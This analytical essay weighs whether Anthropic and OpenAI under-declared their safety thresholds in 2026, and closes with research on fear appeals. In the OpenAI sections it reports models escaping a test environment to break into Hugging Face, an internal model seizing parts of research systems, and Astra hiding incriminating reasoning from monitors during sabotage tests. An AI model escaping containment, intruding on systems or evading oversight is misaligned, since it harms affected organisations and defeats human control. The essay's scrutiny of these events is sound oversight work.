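Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a powerful internal model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of AI companies, welcomed the report. His *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company determined to hide its position would probably not have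 volunteered so much, but it could be candid about most things and still slant the sentence about its threshold.

The July revision of the RSP also reduced the number of employees who could compare the two versions. It requires Anthropic to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The company said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

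### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had begun a much closer investigation two days before the August report came out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

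The main public measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows METR's results beside earlier estimates. Those from the two system cards are taken from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

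| Source of estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, about late September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for a later Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from AECI, November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
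| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judged, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The result was lower when all developers were included, and METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

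All the central estimates cluster below two, as one would expect if a company were avoiding a declaration. But METR had no threshold of its own to avoid crossing, and its figure was almost the same as the one it had derived from Anthropic's August report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not looking for a dramatic result either. METR's measure was not entirely separate from Anthropic's, which weakens the agreement as evidence, but the agreement still makes it unlikely that Anthropic simply adjusted its number to stay below two.

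The current policy's threshold requires the pace of progress to double relative to both the historical pace and the pace expected without AI, so the cause of the acceleration matters as well as its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI was responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the company would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate without it. On this reading, METR's central figures put progress at only about 1.6 times the pace expected without AI (1.9/1.18), which is below the threshold.

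Cotra read the same findings differently. She compared the new pace with the old one and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not worked on the investigation or seen the redacted evidence. Her conclusion has some support because AI was probably already helping a little before October 2025, which would make the true acceleration larger than in METR's comparison.

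Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could increase the danger, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. The company did let METR publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it.

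### What a figure of 1.97 can support

In its separate review of the August report, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Both views fit an estimate of 1.97, as a rough calculation shows. If the uncertainty around that figure was proportionally as wide as that around METR's later estimate of 1.9, and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat.

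The estimate would therefore have been good evidence that progress had sped up a lot, but very poor evidence of whether the true figure was above two. An estimate of 2.03 instead of 1.97 would have raised the probability that it was to only slightly above half. To learn much from the difference between 1.97 and 2, Anthropic would have needed a far more precise measurement. Even with a 95% interval as narrow as 1.9 to 2.05, there would have been about a 22% chance that the true figure was above two.

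Whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed depends on the burden of proof. Under the "cannot rule out" standard that it applied to biological weapons in May 2025, a probability near 46% would clearly have called for a declaration, or at least the corresponding safeguards. But the policy in force in August 2026 required a declaration only if Anthropic determined that it had crossed the threshold, and it could reasonably say that it had not determined this.

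### The filings of October and November

Anthropic changed its answer in a series of securities filings between 26 October and 10 November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first week of November, as Cotra reports, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with its system card on 9 November, and the next day it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

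The policy allows a declaration on that basis, since it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Declaring early is also more useful than waiting for proof, because it leaves more time to prepare. But this declaration let the company acknowledge the threshold without saying that any existing model had crossed it, so it didn't settle whether METR was right about July.

The timing fits several motives. The declaration came a day after a product launch and shortly before a record share sale, as one would expect if Anthropic wanted to publicize its technical lead. It also came five days after METR's findings made "not yet by a factor of 2" hard to defend. Anthropic may also have acted partly out of fear of an investor lawsuit. The timing alone doesn't establish which motive mattered most, or whether Anthropic simply finished its analysis that week.

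### Under-declaration or honest uncertainty

The best evidence of under-declaration is that Anthropic's policy already allowed it in August to declare the threshold crossed if it expected to reach two before long. Its central estimate was then just below two and its data showed that progress was accelerating, which would normally lead a company to expect that. Three months later, Anthropic made the declaration on that expectation. Together with the July revision and the gap between the public and private wording, this suggests that Anthropic's criteria may have warranted an earlier declaration.

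Anthropic could reply that the policy required more than a number close to two. The company also had to find it plausible that automation explained much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and the policy does not specify a time horizon for "expect". Most of the METR researchers who examined the private evidence leaned towards Anthropic's view of its July models. These are real grounds for doubt, and the published evidence does not show that Anthropic invented them.

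It is also unclear what the company would have gained from the delay. By August it had already dropped the automatic pause that crossing this threshold once triggered. A declaration would have required an outside review if the report was significantly redacted, but METR had begun its investigation before the report came out. Anthropic was willing to raise alarm more generally. As Chan and Huamani note, on 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. However, his appeal let Anthropic warn of the danger without declaring that it had crossed its own threshold.

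Honest uncertainty explains most of this record, including why Anthropic made no declaration in August. It does not fully explain why Anthropic told the public less about its doubts than it wrote privately. The company probably under-reported how close it was to the threshold, and it may have declared up to three months late. A stronger conclusion would require the redacted evidence, especially whatever Anthropic learned between August and November about the models it was about to build.

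In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. When models outgrow the available tests, a company has more room to say that it can't yet be sure. It is also less able to prove that a model is safe, so more verdicts will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

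## OpenAI's first "Critical" designation

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a specific model, Astra, at "Critical", the highest level of its scale. This was more definite than Anthropic's later declaration in November, which rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. OpenAI's designation is the hardest case to explain for the hypothesis that companies avoid declaring their most serious thresholds crossed. How strongly it counts against the hypothesis depends on what the level required of OpenAI and whether an earlier model had already reached it.

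OpenAI set two alternative criteria for Critical capability in cybersecurity. The first requires "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) The second requires "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said this threshold "sounds extremely high".

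OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can specify a standard long before it can meet one. Under this promise and the requirement for safeguards during development, OpenAI could halt briefly and then resume work with protections that it has itself judged adequate.

### A narrow reading in February

OpenAI first applied the High level in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, which led to an argument about how the company interprets its framework's rules. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, if the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

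The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that this was also a legal accusation, because California's SB 53 has since January required large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

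The argument was about the phrase "in conjunction with" in the framework's table, which describes each danger in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. According to the danger column, a model could get round OpenAI's controls if it had High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that it needed the extra safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

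That reading is possible, since a rule's stated purpose can limit its scope, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would do no severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it with evidence that the model lacked autonomy. Instead, it said the requirement did not apply, which is easier to defend because it leaves less to prove.

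OpenAI had been open about the High rating. The dispute was over what the rating required it to do, and OpenAI was interpreting its own ambiguous text. A company that can later narrow the consequences of a declaration has less reason to avoid making one, so a prompt declaration is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears.

### The models that OpenAI didn't call Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased research model did most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High.

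Four days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought the company had passed its highest threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the criteria would lead to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

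OpenAI did not answer the question. It told Nolan that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. Johnson acknowledged that the company had some room for dispute, because the criteria require exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have included the most severe kind.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High rather than Critical. It does not appear to have published a rating for the other, the research model. OpenAI later described Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, which implies that the research model had not, but it gave no reasons for placing the research model lower.

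In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is close to the second Critical criterion, but there are reasonable arguments for a lower rating. The agents worked as a large group over several days and shared what they found, whereas the criteria describe the abilities of a single model. They also attacked only a few organisations, which does not show that they could break into many well-protected critical systems.

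OpenAI never meant to release the research model, but that is a poor reason for leaving it unrated. The framework can cover agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI had a procedure for determining whether the framework covered this model.

At first, OpenAI probably failed to recognise the danger, and so could not declare a threshold crossed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had not been monitoring the research model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's abilities. By late July, though, OpenAI knew what the model had done.

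OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July, so a Critical rating would not have forced it to give up any more work. But the rating would have amounted to admitting that the company had developed a Critical model without the safeguards it had promised. Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* describes a formal demand from state prosecutors that the company keep evidence about the break-in. Because of such legal exposure, a company that has missed a crossing can have more reason to stay silent, even after dealing with the danger, than one that sees a crossing coming.

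### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI handled Astra much more openly.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity |
| 21 July | Disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Described its training pause and a plan to revise the framework |
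| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. It said it based the conclusion on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It may have had earlier grounds for suspicion, because on 19 July another internal model from the same family as Astra had taken control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. But that model had gone through different final training and had built on access that earlier agents left behind, so its behavior was uncertain evidence about Astra. Even counting from 19 July, OpenAI took less than three weeks to reach its conclusion.

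The evidence for the final rating came from standard tests and trials supervised by experts. Astra scored 100% on one public test of its ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

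OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the trials, in which experts set a goal and monitored safety but could not give the model ideas or steer its work. After 29 hours, Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser, though that copy turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to do the same to the official version. In a separate trial, it took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

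Irregular, an outside firm, tested the models on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven most difficult challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results do not clearly meet the literal criteria. OpenAI's own experts described success against one browser and one operating system, whereas the first criterion requires "many" critical systems and exploits of every severity. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings and the vague wording that Johnson had pointed out in July to justify keeping Astra at High. It rated the model Critical anyway, which is evidence against the idea that it always interprets its thresholds in its own favour.

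### What the declaration cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped a significant number of research tasks involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

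Only some of this resulted from declaring a threshold crossed. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and gave it time to secure its training systems. It would have needed to do that even if Astra had been much weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who said Astra's release was delayed partly by the general pause after the break-in and partly by extra time spent on safety.

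The measures that OpenAI tied directly to its 7 August finding were narrower. It applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, not only training and tests. These measures take money and time, but OpenAI has not published a separate estimate for them.

The rating may also have helped OpenAI commercially by advertising its AI to security teams. According to Forlini, the company regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. The rating could still be sincere, but a commercial benefit would make it easier to announce.

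### Prompt honesty or convenient timing

The favourable interpretation is that OpenAI warned the public within a day, slowed down while it investigated, and then reported an unwelcome result. No outsider had results from Astra that would have forced OpenAI to speak. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says the company informed the administration voluntarily. According to Fortune (2026), the training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

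A more sceptical interpretation is that the designation stopped very little, because OpenAI had already put in place the requirements that would end the duty to halt. In the 1 September announcement that declared Astra Critical, OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

OpenAI may have planned that sequence, or the investigation and the security work may have taken about equally long. The dates of the expert trials would help show which. The browser trial took 41 hours in total and the operating system trial no more than 12, but OpenAI gave no dates for either. If it had both results by the middle of August, it probably delayed the formal rating until the safeguards were ready. It issued the rating almost immediately if the results came at the end of the month.

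Whether OpenAI fulfilled its duty to halt depends on when the duty began. If the duty began with the formal rating, OpenAI did not need to stop, because it had specified its Critical safeguards by then. If the duty began when Astra acquired the ability, OpenAI's record is less clear. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 18 August it was still defining and introducing the stronger security requirements. A strict reading of "halt further development" could rule this out. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, that it had suspended the work that didn't meet its new requirements, and that the continuing work helped it test the safeguards.

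No prominent critic appears to have argued in detail that OpenAI broke this promise over Astra. When Calvin and the others raised the duty to halt in July, they were talking about the models that attacked Hugging Face. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cautioned that a temporary pause might not be enough, but that concern is about the strength of the promise rather than whether OpenAI kept it.

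The announcement of 7 August is the best evidence against under-declaration. OpenAI made it before it had finished its tests or could say when Astra would be safe to release, and it publicly committed itself to more work. The formal rating on 1 September adds less, because OpenAI had already taken on most of the burden of declaring by then. The unrated research model is better evidence for the hypothesis, but it is far from conclusive because the criteria were ambiguous and OpenAI shut the model down. The company was much more willing to declare a danger that it had caught in time and could present with a remedy than to classify one that it had caught too late.

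### Release and reaction

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to extend access gradually to other defenders. It also warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

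OpenAI relied on several layers of protection when it judged the safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If repeated attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time, since 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters, applies stricter limits to risky accounts, and looks for signs of misuse afterwards.

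One of these layers, the monitoring of the model's reasoning, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI said it saw this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often in other tests. Still, the announcement two days earlier had presented the monitoring of Astra's reasoning as a safeguard without mentioning that it had become less reliable.

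Outsiders could not fully check the decision to release. OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal report, and the company published only a summary of it. OpenAI left out some details because they could help attackers. That is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust OpenAI for both the rating and the claim that the danger is under control.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. This is roughly what Karnofsky had feared, that if one company slowed down alone, a rival could present the pause as a sign of weaker safety. Axios also observed that neither company was actually stopping.

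Governments reacted more to the break-in than to the rating. The AI Kill Switch Act had already reached Congress in July, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, and the state prosecutors' demand also concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement came after an incident that had shown the danger more vividly than a rating could, and with a promise that the new model would be safe to use. It is therefore hard to tell how much the word "Critical" itself alarmed anyone.

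### After the highest level

OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity rating above Critical, so a successor to Astra could be far more dangerous and would receive the same rating. The company could add a higher level, redefine Critical so that Astra falls below it, or stop relying on levels and set separate conditions for each new model. Redefining Critical would make future declarations rarer. If every later model is also rated Critical, the rating might become a routine line in system cards.

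OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the plan to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants the revision to unify its new safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models will be able to do.

The revision is late by the framework's own terms, since the 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI rated Astra under that text and does not appear to have published a new one by early December. It therefore worked out its Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. This gave it practical knowledge it would have lacked earlier, but also a reason to choose standards it could meet quickly.

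A revision could loosen the rules as well as tighten them. In 2025 OpenAI tightened them by making AI self-improvement a separate tracked category, but loosened them by dropping persuasion from the dangers it tracked and adding its exception for rivals' models. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

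The duty to halt development will be the most revealing part of the new version. OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document repeats the Critical cyber criteria as Tier 3, but its mitigations section forbids only deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. The promise to halt development comes from the voluntary framework, so OpenAI could probably remove it without changing the rules it has written for regulators.

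OpenAI has not yet used its Critical level in biology or AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78% on a test of debugging research experiments, below the threshold OpenAI associates with even the High level of self-improvement. In biology, Astra or a version of it without refusals took four tests meant to detect Critical ability. The best scores on three of them were between 60% and 88% of the threshold. On the fourth, where lower is better, the best score was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. If OpenAI were avoiding a declaration, one might expect scores clustered just short of the thresholds, and these are not. But three of the four tests were new, OpenAI called all four thresholds preliminary, and it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods.

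## What frightening messages do to an audience

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. Psychological research suggests that giving people something useful to do persuades them more than making a serious danger sound even worse. If that is also true of AI, an institution that wants people to act gains little by keeping its warnings as frightening as possible, though one that wants attention might gain more. Some institutions present a response along with the danger. OpenAI announced Astra's danger together with its safeguards, and the Doomsday Clock's board pairs its warnings with advice to leaders.

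### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Frightening messages persuaded people in some early experiments and had the opposite effect in others. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results.

In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by changing their habits. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat, or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate them. Either response is stronger when the perceived threat is greater.

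Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes a critical point at which perceived threat outweighs perceived efficacy. Suppose someone's confidence in the recommended action is 6 out of 10. As the perceived threat rises from 2 to 5, they become more willing to act, but when it reaches 7 they give up and start managing their fear. Someone with no confidence in the action gives up as soon as they feel threatened. Someone who keeps raising the perceived threat without offering a better remedy can therefore lose people who were willing to act.

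People may also fail to act because they aren't frightened enough. In 1988 US health and environmental officials urged about 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and easy, but few people responded, because they didn't think radon was very dangerous or that their own homes had much of it.

Witte puts fallout from nuclear weapons in the opposite category, hazards that people dread but feel unable to do anything about. People in that position may want practical information more than they want further discussion of the risk. After the Chernobyl accident, a survey near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and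 the effects of radiation.

The model fits political dangers less well than personal ones. Witte counts angry protest by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, but protest may be one of the few things an ordinary citizen can do about a reactor or an AI company, and it sometimes works. Witte's classification makes sense for a health risk such as skin cancer, which people can reduce with sunscreen but not by protesting.

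### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendations than about 61% of the comparison group.

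| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| The same, where the message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| The same, without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| The same, where the recommended action was needed only once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
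| The same, where people had to keep repeating the action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear against moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Frightening messages were about twice as effective when they said that the recommended action worked or that people could carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Raising the fear from moderate to high made no detectable difference, but only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

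Messages changed behaviour when they stressed both how severe a danger was and that the audience was at risk. Those that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Warnings about the end of civilisation could easily have the same weakness, since readers may agree that it would be terrible without feeling that it will happen to them.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were less optimistic about frightening people. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In a separate article, Peters and colleagues called threatening communication "at best an ineffective method".

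The two reviews disagree mainly because they set different standards for evidence. A co-author of the stricter review, writing on the website Sciencer (2016), criticised earlier reviews for selecting studies too loosely. The six studies in the stricter review address the more useful question of whether behaviour changes, since people often change their minds without changing what they do, but six studies are too few to answer it very precisely. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but much of it was about attitudes and intentions.

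They also recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, but not whether people felt able to act. A smoker who sees a frightening picture without advice may already believe they can quit and quitting would help. The positive effect of messages without efficacy statements is therefore weak evidence that fear works on people who feel helpless.

Some of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues included compared people with low and high efficacy directly. Wong and Cappella, with almost 280 people in each comparison, found an effect of −0.01 when efficacy was low and 0.81 when it was high. In a much smaller study, Self and Rogers found that the frightening message backfired when efficacy was low, with an effect of −0.55, compared with 0.64 when it was high. But Wurtele and Maddux found their largest effect, 1.42, when the message didn't include anything about efficacy. Researchers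 on both sides of the argument now agree that frightening messages have at best small effects on people who feel unable to act, but they still disagree about whether such messages backfire.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

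### Dangers that people share

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than a disease with a vaccine, because it is a remote danger that no individual can prevent. A person who gets vaccinated benefits whatever their neighbours do. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention well but were generally poor at getting people to engage with the problem. An institution that judges its warnings by press coverage could therefore conclude that fear works even when the warnings have persuaded hardly anyone to act.

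When a danger is shared, how much one person's action helps also depends on what other people do. In later experiments, participants who learned about climate risks became more concerned and donated more to environmental causes, but they did not cooperate more in games where others could benefit without contributing. This was partly because they feared that the others wouldn't do their share. Some preferred to leave the problem to institutions, especially institutions they trusted. A company that frightens the public may likewise persuade people that the danger is real and that somebody more powerful should deal with it.

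People who believe that catastrophe is near may still support action to prevent it. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse Now* describes a survey in which people who thought that humans were bringing about the imminent end of the world supported more extreme action against global risks. People who thought that divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five groups of risks, one of which included unregulated AI. The extreme measures included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem. The participants already held their beliefs about the apocalypse, so the survey doesn't show how a warning would affect them. But it fits the idea that people's response to a danger depends partly on whether they think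 humans can control it.

Anxiety can also benefit the institution that causes it. According to *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, a chapter on political psychology, anxious people seek out information (especially about threats), trust relevant experts and government agencies, and support policies that promise protection. Their party loyalties affect whom they regard as a relevant expert. A board of scientists or a safety-minded company could therefore gain attention and trust even if the anxiety never leads to a useful policy. This gives institutions a reason to sound alarming, but it doesn't give them a reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed.

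### Experiments on AI warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment with 10,800 participants, who remained concerned about present problems even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is evidence against the argument, often made by critics, that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. In a summary quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes says that people consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The experiment therefore gives little support to an institution that stays silent about a catastrophic danger for fear of crowding out other concerns. But it studied what people worried about, and they may not have acted on either kind of risk.

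In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked more directly which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling from each. Jobs and children came top and existential risk came last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

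This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the highest- or lowest-ranked message would persuade anyone. Participants also only said what would move them. The researchers want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, which gives them a reason to look for effective messages but no obvious reason to favour messages about jobs over those about extinction. The survey took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the company declarations of 2026, which may have made the more extreme dangers seem less abstract.

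Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that talk of extinction fails partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, an explanation that comes from terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of that theory on their collection of mostly health-related messages and found no support for any of them. Two other explanations from Trippenbach and colleagues seem more plausible: people have no personal experience of an AI takeover, and they underestimate how quickly exponential growth can change things.

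A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a more encouraging result for people who warn of extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then discussed objections with a moderator and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

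If a frightening argument usually led to denial, some of the newcomers should have lowered their estimates. But people who avoid frightening subjects probably didn't go to an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its authors, and some participants may have given the answers they thought were expected. It also measured beliefs immediately after the event, so it can't show whether anyone stayed worried or acted on it.

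### Responses to the Doomsday Clock

Economists and doctors have compared the Doomsday Clock's settings with national statistics. Slemrod (1986) reasoned that people who expect a nuclear war have less reason to save, and used the Clock as one measure of how threatened Americans felt. In an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), Slemrod found that the threat had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, but did not consider the evidence conclusive. If the effect is real, fear of war led people to spend more and plan less, which does nothing to prevent a war. However, the hand had moved only ten times by 1982, and it showed the views of the Bulletin's experts, which may have differed from how the public felt.

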